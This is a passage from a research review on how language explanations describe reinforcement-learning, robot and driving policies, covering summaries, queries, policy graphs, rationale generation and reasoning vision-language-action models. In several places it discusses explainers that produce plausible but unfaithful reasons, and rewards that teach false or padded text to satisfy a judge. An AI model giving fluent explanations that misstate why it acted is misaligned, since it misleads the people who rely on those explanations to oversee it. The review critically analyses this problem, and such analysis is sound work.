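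Admoni and colleagues describe both scores as consistently above 0.8, which is true of the averages but not of every agent. Coverage was 69% for the wide-view Unlock agent and 74% for an agent that dodges moving obstacles. These lower scores are partly due to disagreement among the experts. For the Unlock agent, the summary covered 92% of one expert's points but only half of another's.

After watching two minutes of video, an expert can judge what an agent appears to do, but not much about how it decides. All three experts rejected the claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls". That agent has no checking action, and its network receives whatever is in view at every step. A language model can easily write claims like this, but they are hard to test from a log of behaviour. Admoni writes that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as summaries become more abstract and fluent.

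The researchers also recruited 200 people online for a user study and analysed the answers of 192. Each participant watched a long video of one of the Unlock agents, then rated its SySLLM text summary and a set of clips that HIGHLIGHTS, an established method, had selected for importance and variety. Most participants (75.5%) thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

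A separate task tested whether the summaries helped people recognise an agent. Participants received either the text or the clips and picked the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, participants who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the clips.

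Participants' comments help to explain the gap between the two results. Several liked that the text explained why the agent acted as it did, and one reported learning about "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. The agent is a neural network and contains no such code. The language model had inferred the rule from the log, and the participant took it for a description of the agent's internal workings.

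### Asking to see a sequence of events

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the user choose what to see, whereas a program makes that choice for selected clips and written summaries. The system stores recordings of an agent and labels every frame with predicates, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". The user specifies through menus how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, a user can search for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point is no longer behind a car.

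The system translates the query into temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It reads a recording forwards to find where the described sequence ends, then backwards to find where it begins. The search took about 0.2 seconds on average.

The main tests used a simulated highway. The agent's actions were discrete (speed up, slow down, change lane), but its states were numeric positions and speeds. In a study, 40 people recruited online matched queries to clips or descriptions, and they were correct about 90% of the time on four of the six questions.

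A second study tested whether queries help people find a fault. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and just above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students had to work out what triggered the change. Four of the eight who used queries found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips.

Those groups are too small for a firm comparison, but how their guesses changed is informative. The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses, averaging 2.0 out of 3 against the other group's 1.0. After looking for confirmation, the HIGHLIGHTS group fell to 1.4, while the other group rose to 1.9. Three of the five had the right trigger in mind but abandoned it, partly because they couldn't call up the clips that would have confirmed it.

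Queries return videos, but they are also a good way to test sentences about the agent's behaviour. For example, to test the claim "The car always backs up the left slope before it climbs to the flag", a user can ask for runs that start in the valley, end at the flag and never go left of −0.7. One matching clip disproves the claim. If there are none, the claim holds for the recorded runs, though perhaps not for others. Users can test only what the menus allow, and participants often asked for speed and distance, which continuous control would require.

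### Maps of what usually comes next

A policy graph summarises how an agent usually behaves. Its nodes are groups of similar states, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to the next. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced a version of this so that an explanation of one decision could include what normally follows. In later versions, which Saulières surveys, people define the nodes by writing predicates, so every node already has a description in words.

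Answers from earlier policy graphs covered only immediate results, according to *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), which adds goals to the graphs. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to 830 recorded real-world drives of about 20 seconds each in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*. Thresholds turn speed, acceleration and steering into named actions such as "brake" or "turn left", and eleven predicates describe the car and the road ahead.

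The researchers then write a list of "desires", each defined by a set of situations and the actions that would fulfil the desire in them. For the desire to let a pedestrian cross, the situation is a moving car with a crosswalk and a pedestrian in front of it, and the actions are braking and stopping. A state's intention value for a desire is the probability that the agent, starting from that state, will eventually fulfil it.

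The intention value is easy to misstate in words. Suppose that 10% of paths from an ordinary stretch of road lead to a crosswalk with a pedestrian, where the car brakes 90% of the time. The intention value is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on the ordinary stretch and 0.9 at the crosswalk. A template might turn the 0.09 into "The car has little intention of letting pedestrians cross", although the value is low only because pedestrians are rare. Missing data can also distort the value. These recordings don't include the colour of traffic lights, so the method assumes they are red and counts a car that rightly drives through a green light as failing to stop.

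Policy graphs can contain behaviour that never happened. In Mountain Car, for example, the car might cross the valley to the right twice in every run, stalling the first time and reaching the flag the second. If the predicates cover only place and direction, both crossings belong to the node "in the valley, rolling right", and half the arrows from that node lead towards the flag. The graph therefore implies that half of all first crossings succeed, although none did in the recordings. A predicate for speed would fix this example, but a body with 17 state variables allows many more such mistakes.

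### Robots that report on their own day

Robots in homes need to answer questions about hours or months of activity. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that stores a robot's past as a tree, with camera and joint data at the bottom and descriptions in ordinary language at the top. To answer a question, a language model starts at the top and opens only the branches that look relevant. The researchers tested the system on recordings from simulated and real robots.

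Unlike SySLLM's layered summaries, the tree keeps the original data accessible. But a model searching for a dropped cup may not open a branch labelled "tidied the kitchen", because the label doesn't mention the cup. A successor, *Learning to Forget* (2026), builds the tree while the robot works and deletes parts of it, using feedback to learn what is relevant. This saves space, but deleted details can't be recovered to answer later questions.

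Most recent work on robot logs concerns failures. *KITE* (Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub, 2026) converts a long video of a robot arm into a few still frames for a vision-language model to examine. The program picks the moments with the most motion, labels the objects in each frame, and draws a rough overhead map of the scene. It also compares each frame with the next. If the gripper and the nearest object overlap more in the image and their centres are closer together, it records a gain of contact, and if the opposite happens, it records a loss. This test needs no force sensor, but a gripper passing in front of a cup without touching it could trigger it.

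KITE was tested on a benchmark of robot failures, using the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with no extra training. The table gives the share of correct answers without and with KITE.

| Task | Simulated arms | Real arms |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a failure | 52% → 88% | 83% → 84% |
| Identify its type | 26% → 44% | 38% → 43% |
| Locate it | 22% → 55% | 72% → 74% |

The improvement is large in simulation but slight on real robots. Even with KITE, the model misidentified the type of failure more than half the time, and an explanation based on the wrong type is unlikely to be right. Extra training on the benchmark's examples raised its accuracy in identifying the type to 69% in simulation and 58% on real arms.

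However, such training may not carry over to other robots. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) compares models on real failures from an unfamiliar dataset. The general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than models trained specifically on failures, which tended to hallucinate explanations. The paper's system also gives the model the robot's plan, which helps it distinguish a bad plan from a good plan carried out badly.

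These explanations describe the run more than the policy. An engineer who reads "The gripper closed before it reached the mug" learns what went wrong, but still has to test the network to learn why it closed the gripper. In *BrainMem* (2026), a language model reads a household robot's log after each episode and lists the root causes of failure, along with alternatives that could have worked. The log has no record of those alternatives, so they are guesses unless they are simulated.

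### What a moving body adds

Applying SySLLM to HalfCheetah would require a function that captions continuous states and torques. The amount of text would also be a problem. At 30 words per caption, 50 episodes of 1,000 steps would produce 1.5 million words, whereas the wide-view Unlock agent's 50 episodes had only about 1,000 steps in total. Captioning strides of ten steps instead of single steps would reduce the text to 150,000 words, but that is still the length of a long book, and most of the strides would be nearly identical.

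A program first has to measure the strides and group similar ones, then pass the results to the language model with a few examples. For an arm, it would also need to record when contact begins and ends, and whether the hand went where the controller sent it.

Captions from a grid world also hint strongly at the agent's purpose. An agent that keeps turning towards keys in a world with a locked door is probably trying to unlock the door. HalfCheetah's captions mention no objects, so a model might well write "It runs forward efficiently", which fits any competent policy for the task. The summary needs comparisons to describe a particular policy, for example with an earlier version of the same controller.

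Rare events are the hardest to capture in a log of runs. Suppose HalfCheetah flips onto its back in one run out of 100. The chance that a log of 50 runs contains no flip is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A 95% chance of recording at least one flip would require roughly 300 runs.

Even if the log records a flip, the summary may omit it. If 49 runs average 4.2 metres per second and one averages zero, the overall average is still 4.1. A model asked for recurring patterns may leave out something that happened only once. If it summarises the log in parts and then summarises those summaries, a flip mentioned in only one part can be dropped in any later round. Choosing the most typical of several candidate summaries at the end makes omission more likely, because if only two of ten mention the flip, the chosen one probably doesn't.

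Recording more runs of the same kind won't always show how a policy handles mistakes. Liu (2026) points out in *LIBERO-RECOVER* that the best policies now succeed almost every time on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks for robot arms, but that these tasks begin from predefined starting positions and leave recovery from mistakes largely unmeasured. A log of successful runs can't show what the arm does after it drops something. To find out, someone has to start the arm with the object already on the floor, or start a running agent on its back, and record what happens.

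Unusual runs also need a separate step to make sure they are reported. A program can find the slowest run, the largest torque and the lowest position of the body, and require the summary to describe each one with its episode number, for example, "In run 37 it landed on its back after 212 steps and did not get up."

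## Training a model to write the explanations

Zhang and colleagues guided GPT-4's explanations by adding a decision path to the prompt, without changing the model. Another option is to train a model to write the explanations, either on example explanations or with a reward for good ones.

Nobody has a collection of true explanations to train on, because engineers don't know why a controller takes a particular action, such as pushing left. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the reasons people give for their own moves, and the model learns to produce similar explanations.

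### Players who talk through their moves

*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to get past cars and cross a river on floating logs. The actions are discrete, since the frog can only step in one of four directions or stay put. Twelve players recorded themselves thinking aloud and matched their remarks to individual moves, which produced 225 pairs of remarks and moves. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar remarks for each kind of situation, so that they could mark a network's answers as right or wrong.

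They then trained a network of the kind used to translate between human languages. The network took the board before a move, the move and the board afterwards as input, and produced a sentence. On new cases from three boards, the sentence matched the correct rule of the grammar 69% to 80% of the time. Always choosing the most common rule would have been correct at most 20% of the time.

This shows that the network learned which remark suits which situation. The score doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, and the researchers chose the name "rationalisation" to make that clear. People often can't tell how they reached a decision and give a plausible reason when asked, but listeners find such reasons informative. The network was supposed to do the same for a machine, explaining each move as if a human had made it. The researchers wanted explanations that were quick and easy to understand, and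 accepted that these might not reflect how the agent decides. They also noted that reinforcement-learning agents don't learn to play Frogger the way people do, which makes human reasons a doubtful guide to the agent's.

In a study, 53 people watched three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationalisations, one announced its moves and one displayed numbers. People ranked the rationalising robot first most often, and one participant felt able to understand its thinking, although the thoughts it expressed came from the human players.

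Two years later, in *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) dropped the grammar and trained on players' spoken explanations. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while a microphone recorded the player's reason, and 60 players supplied more than 2,000 examples. Players could correct the automatic transcripts, but the researchers did no other cleaning. One generated rationale mentions waiting until the "laws" are aligned, presumably a transcription error for "logs". The researchers also changed the name from "rationalisation" to "rationale generation", partly because the old name can suggest making excuses.

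They trained two versions. One received only a 7 × 7 window around the frog, which was enough for a reinforcement-learning agent to play well. The other received the whole board, and its longer rationales sounded more like planning. Of the 65 people who compared the two, 48 had more confidence in the agent with the whole-board rationales and 15 in the other.

However, if the agent observes only the window, a whole-board rationale can mention a log that the agent has no information about, so people may prefer the version that is more likely to be false. The study could not test this because human players made the moves in its videos. *Human-centered Explainable AI*, a 2020 account of the project, describes the aim of the first stage as an existence proof that a program could generate satisfactory rationales. The experiments support that, but they are not evidence about why a learned policy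 acts as it does.

### Looking where the controller looks

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to connect the words to the controller, and they did so with continuous actions. Their network receives the last four images from a dashboard camera, along with measurements such as speed, and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. (It learned by imitating human drivers rather than by reinforcement learning, but its commands are just as hard to explain.)

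The training text comes from BDD-X, a dataset built for this purpose from 6,984 videos from human-driven cars, each about 40 seconds long. Online workers who knew US driving rules imagined they were driving instructors and marked when each action began and ended. They then wrote what the driver did and, in a separate box, why. One example is "The car is moving into the left lane", with the reason "because the school bus in front of it is stopping". The dataset contains more than 26,000 such annotations.

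Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons are observers' guesses about human drivers. The reasons may also not match the controller's output. For example, if the driver brakes for a pedestrian but the network predicts a steady speed, the annotation still explains the braking.

Attention is meant to narrow this gap. The controller divides each image into 12 × 20 = 240 regions and gives each region a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the controller bases its commands on the weighted sum of the regions' features:

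summary of the image = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₂₄₀x₂₄₀

Here x is a region's features and α is its weight. The researchers compared three ways of linking this to the network that writes the text:

- With strong alignment, the text network receives the controller's own weighted summary.
- With weak alignment, it chooses its own weights, but training penalises it for differing from the controller.
- With no alignment, it chooses its own weights freely. The researchers call this version rationalisation.

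The penalty for weak alignment is proportional to:

Σ α_controller × log(α_controller / α_text)

Suppose the controller puts a weight of 0.8 on a traffic light and 0.2 on the car in front. The sum is 0 if the text network uses the same weights and about 0.83 if it reverses them. Only the text network adjusts, because the controller is already trained.

Human judges then rated explanations for 250 clips and accepted 165 with weak alignment, 160 with no alignment and 156 with strong alignment. The five-clip difference between weak and no alignment is too small to show that alignment helps. Weak alignment had a clearer lead, 69.5 to 62.0, on an automatic score for overlap with the annotators' wording. But both tests compare the text with what an observer would find reasonable, so they measure plausibility.

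Generic reasons can also do well on the automatic score, since a reason like "because the light is red" fits many clips of a car stopping. The researchers looked at clips where two annotators had described the action in identical words. The two annotators' reasons scored 201 against each other, but a reason taken from a different clip with the same action still scored 137.

Alignment makes the text network draw on roughly the same parts of the image as the controller. In one example, the unaligned version wrote that the car was turning right and overlooked a slow car ahead, while the aligned versions mentioned the slow car. But the text network can attend to the correct traffic light and still misdescribe it, or mention the light when the controller was responding to a car in the same region.

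A region with a large weight may have had no effect on the action, as with the facts in HEX-RL. An earlier method removed such regions, which shrank the highlighted area by about 60%, but Kim and colleagues left this filtering for future work. Regions with no weight still have some influence, because the controller uses every region's features to calculate the weights.

The setting that produced the best text made the attention easier to read by concentrating the weights on fewer regions, but it also raised the controller's average error in acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared. The text network receives the predicted acceleration as a number, but annotations like "The car slows down" contain no amounts, so the network can't learn from them to explain why the car brakes hard rather than gently.

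Later datasets added more detail about objects. According to the review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), BDD-OIA annotates complicated scenes from BDD-X with the objects that influence the decision. For another extension, BDD-3AA, human evaluators found explanations based on objects more persuasive than ones based on pixels, and adding text increased their trust, though neither result shows that the explanations were correct.

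### Copying a stronger model

Language models can now supply the training text. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) compared training a model with two ways of using one without further training. The agents had discrete actions, two in CartPole and four in Lunar Lander. For each action, the models received the state and the attributions for its sensor readings.

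- In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons through the physics and the agent's goal, then writes one explanation. The prompt describes the effect of each action and warns of common mistakes.
- In tree search, the model also criticises its explanation, rewrites it and scores the result. It does this four times, and the program returns the version with the highest score.
- In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on 500 explanations per task, written by OpenAI's o1-preview and checked by hand. Afterwards it needs only the state, the action and the attributions.

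Experts marked explanations for 15 states per task, with marks averaged over three runs. The soundness mark, from 0 to 2, measures whether the explanation gets the physics right and links the action to the goal. A second mark, which the researchers call fidelity, measures whether the explanation names the readings with the largest attributions, not how well a surrogate copies a policy. The two marks were usually close, so the table, which covers Lunar Lander, gives only soundness.

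| Model | Prompting | Tree search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | not tested |
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | not tested |

Fine-tuning brought the smallest model almost level with o1-preview, which had written its training examples. But o1-preview earned full marks from a prompt alone, so the benefit of training was lower cost rather than better explanations. Current models are much stronger than o1-preview and probably have little to gain from fine-tuning on tasks this simple. Tree search also depended on a capable model for criticism and scoring. When DeepSeek R1 took over both, LLaMA 8B's soundness rose from 1.00 to 2.00.

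An explanation can get full marks without giving the agent's actual reason, because the attributions come from the policy but the stated purpose comes from the task description. The engines were either on or off, so the explanations never had to cover how strongly an engine fired.

Belouadah and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the experts. Three models voted on 198 Lunar Lander explanations and agreed with the experts' soundness marks 76% of the time. That is only slightly better than the 75% agreement a judge would get by giving every explanation full marks, since the experts gave full marks to 148 of them.

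The models recognised only one of the 12 partly sound explanations and gave full marks to about 18% of the unsound ones. They tended to accept fluent text with a few correct statements, even when the rest was as vague as "stabilizes rotation". If such a judge supplied the reward, an explainer could learn to pad a weak reason with safe, well-written remarks.

Some evidence of this problem comes from outside continuous control. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on the task of spotting AI-written text. People were right 63.7% of the time when the model writing the explanations was rewarded by a simulation of human decisions, but only 51.0% of the time when it was trained on an AI judge's preferences.

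### Rewarding a correct guess

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, reward an explanation if a reader can work out from it what the agent did. One of their tests uses small battles in StarCraft II, where each unit chooses among named actions such as moving east. Training works like this:

1. The explainer receives four consecutive steps of the game, with the last action missing.
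2. It writes an analysis of what the unit is doing.
3. A second language model, the reader, receives the same steps and the analysis, and estimates how likely each possible action is.
4. The explainer earns more reward the more likely the reader finds the action that the unit really took.

The action has to be missing because the explainer could otherwise write "It moved east" and collect the full reward. Each sentence also earns its own reward, which is the change it makes to the reader's estimate:

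reward for sentence k = p(true action after k sentences) − p(true action after k − 1 sentences)

If the estimate for "east" rises from 0.25 to 0.30 after the first sentence and to 0.70 after the second, the rewards for the two sentences are 0.05 and 0.40.

The readers are small models that make mistakes, so Yang and colleagues train a flow model on cases in which the reader guessed correctly, and use its average output as the reward instead of the reader's own estimates. A flow model is a network that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data. They claim to prove that this reward comes close to the judgements of human readers, provided that the language models' errors behave like Gaussian noise. The proof doesn't work, because it treats the distance between the models' judgements and the human ones as zero, while the paper's next lemma gives a positive value for it.

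The flow model helped in practice. In the final test, GPT-4o read the explanations and identified the missing StarCraft action from 76.4% of them. The figure was 64.0% when training had used the small readers' estimates directly, and 45.5% for explanations from o3-mini, which had not been trained on the task.

The other tests used multiple-choice questions and household robots with named actions. The human study covered only mathematics questions, for which a good explanation is a correct solution. People given the explanations chose the right answer 89% of the time, but this doesn't show whether such explanations would help anyone understand a StarCraft unit, let alone a robot's torques.

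A reader can also predict an action correctly from a false explanation. Suppose an explainer writes about the Mountain Car at −0.55, "The car is backing away from the flag so that it does not overshoot." A reader would predict a push to the left, which is what the controller does, so the false explanation gets the full reward. Yang and colleagues claim faithfulness only in a "functional and behavioral" sense, meaning that the text leads to the same outputs as the policy, and the overshoot sentence meets that standard here.

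Hiding the action from the explainer also causes problems with unexpected actions, which are the hardest to predict and the ones users are most likely to ask about. If a unit retreats when most would attack, the explainer may argue convincingly for attacking.

Continuous control would require a different reward, because the reader can't assign a probability to every possible push. The reader could guess a number instead, and the explainer could lose reward in proportion to the squared error. For a push of −0.8, a guess of −0.5 has an error of 0.09 and a guess of +0.8 has an error of 2.56. Most of the reward would come from conveying the direction, so the explainer would gain little by explaining the size.

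Smooth movement weakens the signal further. If the last three pushes were all −0.8, the reader will guess −0.8 for the next one without any explanation. An explanation can't improve on that guess, so a true statement about gathering speed for a climb 50 steps later would get no reward.

The reward could instead depend on the reader's guesses about the controller's actions in states that the explainer had not described. For example, the program could place the car at −0.2, rolling quickly to the right. A reader who believed the overshoot explanation would expect the controller to brake by pushing left. A controller that pushes in the direction the car is rolling would push right, so the false explanation would lose its reward. This requires a working copy of the policy, as DAgger does, whereas Yang and colleagues' method uses only recorded states.

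## Controllers that write out their reasoning before moving

An explainer trained on game logs or driving videos describes a controller from the outside. Some newer controllers write their own text, and they write it before they move. Most are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which extend a language model that can process images so that it also outputs movements. The model receives an observation o, such as camera images and an instruction, writes a reasoning trace z, and then outputs an action a. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, express such a policy as a product:

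π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

Suppose a car approaches a red light. If the model writes "Stop for the red light" with probability 0.9, and brakes with probability 0.95 after writing it, it does both with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

The observation appears in both factors, so the action stage can detect the red light in the image and brake regardless of the text. If it always chooses actions from the observation alone, π(a | z, o) equals π(a | o), and the text has no influence on the movement even though it came first.

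Hiding the images from the action stage would close this route, but the text rarely contains the numbers that continuous control needs. A car travelling at 10 metres per second must brake at 2 metres per second squared to stop at a line 25 metres away, and at 1.25 if the line is 40 metres away. "Stop for the red light" fits both cases, so the action stage needs the images to brake at the right rate.

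Zawalski and colleagues applied this approach to robot arms in 2024 and called it embodied chain-of-thought. According to *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), researchers building such early systems usually had a stronger model write reasoning for existing robot recordings, then trained an open VLA on the result. The paper describes the gains as small and says they varied widely between tasks.

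### From a stop sign to 64 waypoints

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models drive cars, and NVIDIA (2026) has since applied them to robot navigation. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first of them and includes a decision at an intersection where all four roads have stop signs. The model gets from the images to a movement in four steps:

1. It receives images from a wide-angle and a telephoto front camera, along with the car's own motion over the past two seconds.
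2. It writes a trace. In this example, the car is stopping because of the stop sign and oncoming traffic, and has to yield to a black SUV and a white pickup truck. After that it will accelerate and go straight on.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, produces 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair contains an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the path bends.
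4. A formula for the motion of a simple vehicle turns these pairs into 64 waypoints, which cover the next 6.4 seconds.

The action expert starts from random numbers and, by default, corrects them ten times:

new a = a + 0.1 × v(a, o, z)

Here v is the correction the network computes from the current numbers, the observation, and the text. Different starting numbers can lead to different paths, so the same text can accompany several movements.

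The fourth step is simple on a straight road. Suppose the car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the expert outputs an acceleration of −2 metres per second squared throughout the stop. After a tenth of a second the speed is 7.8 metres per second, and the first waypoint is 0.1 × (8 + 7.8) / 2 = 0.79 metres ahead. The car stops at the fortieth waypoint, 16 metres away, and the remaining 24 waypoints cover waiting and setting off again. The trace includes a cause and a manoeuvre, but none of these numbers.

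The word "oncoming" also seems wrong, because the reference text for the same scene describes the SUV as coming from the left and the white vehicle from the right. The car has to stop either way, so such an error is hard to notice from its movement.

Later work on the released models confirms that the action expert has access to more than the text. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes it as drawing on everything the language model has stored, including the images, the car's past motion and the reasoning trace. *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5 has the same architecture as R1, with extra reinforcement learning to make the text and the movement agree.

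### One sentence, hundreds of numbers

DeepThinkVLA controls robot arms. In one example from the LIBERO tasks, the arm drops some butter. The model writes that the butter needs to go into the basket, and the arm picks it up again.

After each trace, the model fills 70 slots at once, with seven numbers for each of ten time steps. Six of the numbers move the arm and the seventh controls the gripper. To fill each slot, the model can use the images, the text and the other slots. Every number lies between −1 and 1 and has 2,048 possible levels, about 0.001 apart. The model chooses a level for each slot, so it doesn't need a separate output for each of the enormous number of possible combinations.

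Suppose it takes 80 steps to pick up the butter. In that time the model writes eight traces and 560 numbers, and it may write in every trace that the butter needs to go into the basket. Meanwhile, the hand approaches, slows down, closes and lifts. If the text stays the same, the differences between these movements have to come from the images. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that this is a general problem with reasoning in words, because one step of text covers many stretches of movement and so is only weakly connected to the movement needed now.

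This can also be an advantage for an explanation. "The butter needs to go into the basket" gives a purpose that may lie hundreds of steps ahead, but doesn't explain why the hand slowed down at step 43. The rules and reward estimates for Mountain Car lacked such a purpose.

Many traces cover little beyond the next step, though. Yin and colleagues ran word-based checks on 1,000 traces from the trained model. Nearly all mentioned a relevant object and an action to perform on it, but only 38% explicitly linked the goal or the scene to the next step, and only 37% mentioned more than one stage of the job, such as grasping and placing. They describe most of the traces as statements of the next subgoal.

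### Who writes the reasons

A vision-language-action (VLA) model learns to write out its reasoning from recordings labeled with the reasons for the actions in them. NVIDIA had people and GPT-5 label 700,000 video segments this way for Alpamayo-R1. The paper calls for people to verify the labels on about a tenth of the data.

Each labelled sample lasts eight seconds. The labeller first lists possible causes from the opening two seconds. After watching the remaining six, the labeller picks the manoeuvre from a fixed list of 15 (such as "yield" or "lane change") and writes a reason that uses only causes from the first list. This prevents the labeller from attributing braking to a pedestrian who had not yet appeared.

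Knowing what happens next still affects which cause a labeller chooses. Suppose the first two seconds include both a red light and a person waiting at the kerb. If the car stops and then drives off when the light turns green, with the person still waiting, the labeller will probably name the light. The driving model has to name a cause before the car stops or drives off. GPT-5's labels have the same weakness, because it ranks the causes after receiving the rest of the video and the car's path. Hindsight may well make the label a better explanation of the human driver's behaviour, but training on such labels can also teach the model to name one cause confidently when the images available at the time don't show which cause is right.

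One of NVIDIA's quality rules also favours near causes over distant ones. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, the label should name the car in front, not the light. The convention is sensible, but a model trained on these labels will tend to leave out the more distant cause.

DeepThinkVLA's labels depend more openly on later images. A program selects the images in which the gripper opens or closes and sends them all together to a large vision-language model. For each image, the model writes a short description and the next subtask, which has to match the change between that image and the following one. The instructions forbid it to mention the other images. A label can therefore give "pick up the bowl" as the next subtask because the next image shows the bowl in the gripper, yet read as if it were based on the current image alone. A smaller model trained on these labels annotates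 the frames in between. This process produced 273,465 labelled frames from the LIBERO recordings.

The labels for both systems are an observer's account of someone else's movements, like the BDD-X annotations of human driving. Newer labels can come from a model instead of a person. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends using the larger Alpamayo 2 Super to write the reasoning labels that other driving models learn from. If its labels often give the wrong cause, those models will learn to make the same mistake.

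### Imitation first, then rewards

Both systems first learn to imitate recorded movements and written labels. They then generate their own text and movements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the systems according to a reward.

| | Alpamayo-R1 | DeepThinkVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Movements to imitate | human driving | robot demonstrations |
| Text to imitate | labels from people and GPT-5 | labels from two vision-language models |
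| Reward for movement | close to the human driver's path, smooth, no collisions | success at the task |
| Reward for text | similarity to the label | correct format only |
| Reward for agreement between text and movement | yes | no |

*VLA-Thinker* (2026) trains its model in the same order as DeepThinkVLA, first to imitate synthetic reasoning and then with a reward for success. The model can also obtain visual evidence partway through its reasoning.

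DeepThinkVLA scores each attempt at a task relative to other attempts at the same task. Suppose the model succeeds in six of eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Leaving aside the small reward for format, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a successful attempt scores (1 − 0.75) / 0.43 = +0.58 and a failed one −1.73. Every word and number in an attempt receives the same score, so training favours text that accompanies success, whether or not it is true. If the model wrote something false about the butter but still got it into the basket, the false sentence becomes more likely. Yin and colleagues consider this kind of reward necessary for the text to become useful for action.

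Alpamayo's rewards target the text more directly, but much of what they reward is still imitation. A language model scores each trace from 0 to 5 by how well it matches the label, and part of the movement reward depends on staying close to the human driver's path. To check that the text and movement agree, a program converts the planned path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The table shows the results for a small version of the model as NVIDIA added one reward at a time.

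| Training | Text score | Agreement | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Text and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Text, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the text made the text much more like the labels, but it matched the movement less often than before. Anyone who judged the model by its text would have thought it had improved. Rewarding agreement between the text and the movement fixed this. In one example, the earlier model wrote that the car would stop and then accelerate, but planned a path that stopped halfway and never set off again. The retrained model planned a path that stopped and then accelerated.

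The agreement check tests whether the text matches the manoeuvre, but not whether the stated cause is correct. If the text said that the car was moving right to avoid a cyclist when there were only traffic cones, the check would still pass. Agreement also doesn't prove that the text produced the movement, since the model could generate each separately from the images. Foutter and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often improved Alpamayo's paths without improving its text.

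### How much the text improves performance

The fairest comparison is between versions of a model that differ only in the text they write. *Alpamayo-R1* reports such a comparison for difficult driving scenes. Each version proposed six paths, and the error is the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. A version trained to output only paths had an error of 0.994 metres. Adding simple action labels reduced it to 0.928, and full reasoning reduced it to 0.868. The total improvement is about 13%, and roughly half of it came from the action labels, which give no reasons.

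The researchers also let two versions drive in 75 difficult simulated scenes. With reasoning, the car left the road in 11% of scenes rather than 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of less than one scene. The distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but when close encounters that weren't the car's fault were excluded, it rose only from 0.86 to 0.87. The evidence is therefore stronger that reasoning kept the car on the road than that it prevented dangerous encounters.

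Yin and colleagues trained a version of DeepThinkVLA without any text, keeping the rest of the design and the reinforcement learning the same. It succeeded in 93.8% of LIBERO attempts, compared with 97.0% for the version with text. The gap was wider on the longest tasks (90.2% compared with 96.2%), which fits the idea that text helps most when the goal is many steps away.

How the model outputs its movements matters as well. Adding the same kind of text to an older model that outputs action tokens one after another lowered its success rate from 85.5% to 81.3%. With imitation training only, DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 45% of attempts on a real two-armed robot. That test didn't include a version without text, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning helps on a real robot.

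The latest Alpamayo releases differ from the first in size and training, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of the text. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), for example, reports a 48.9% improvement in simulated driving for Alpamayo 2 Edge, a small model meant to run inside a car. The gain came from reinforcement learning in a simulator that responds to the car's movements.

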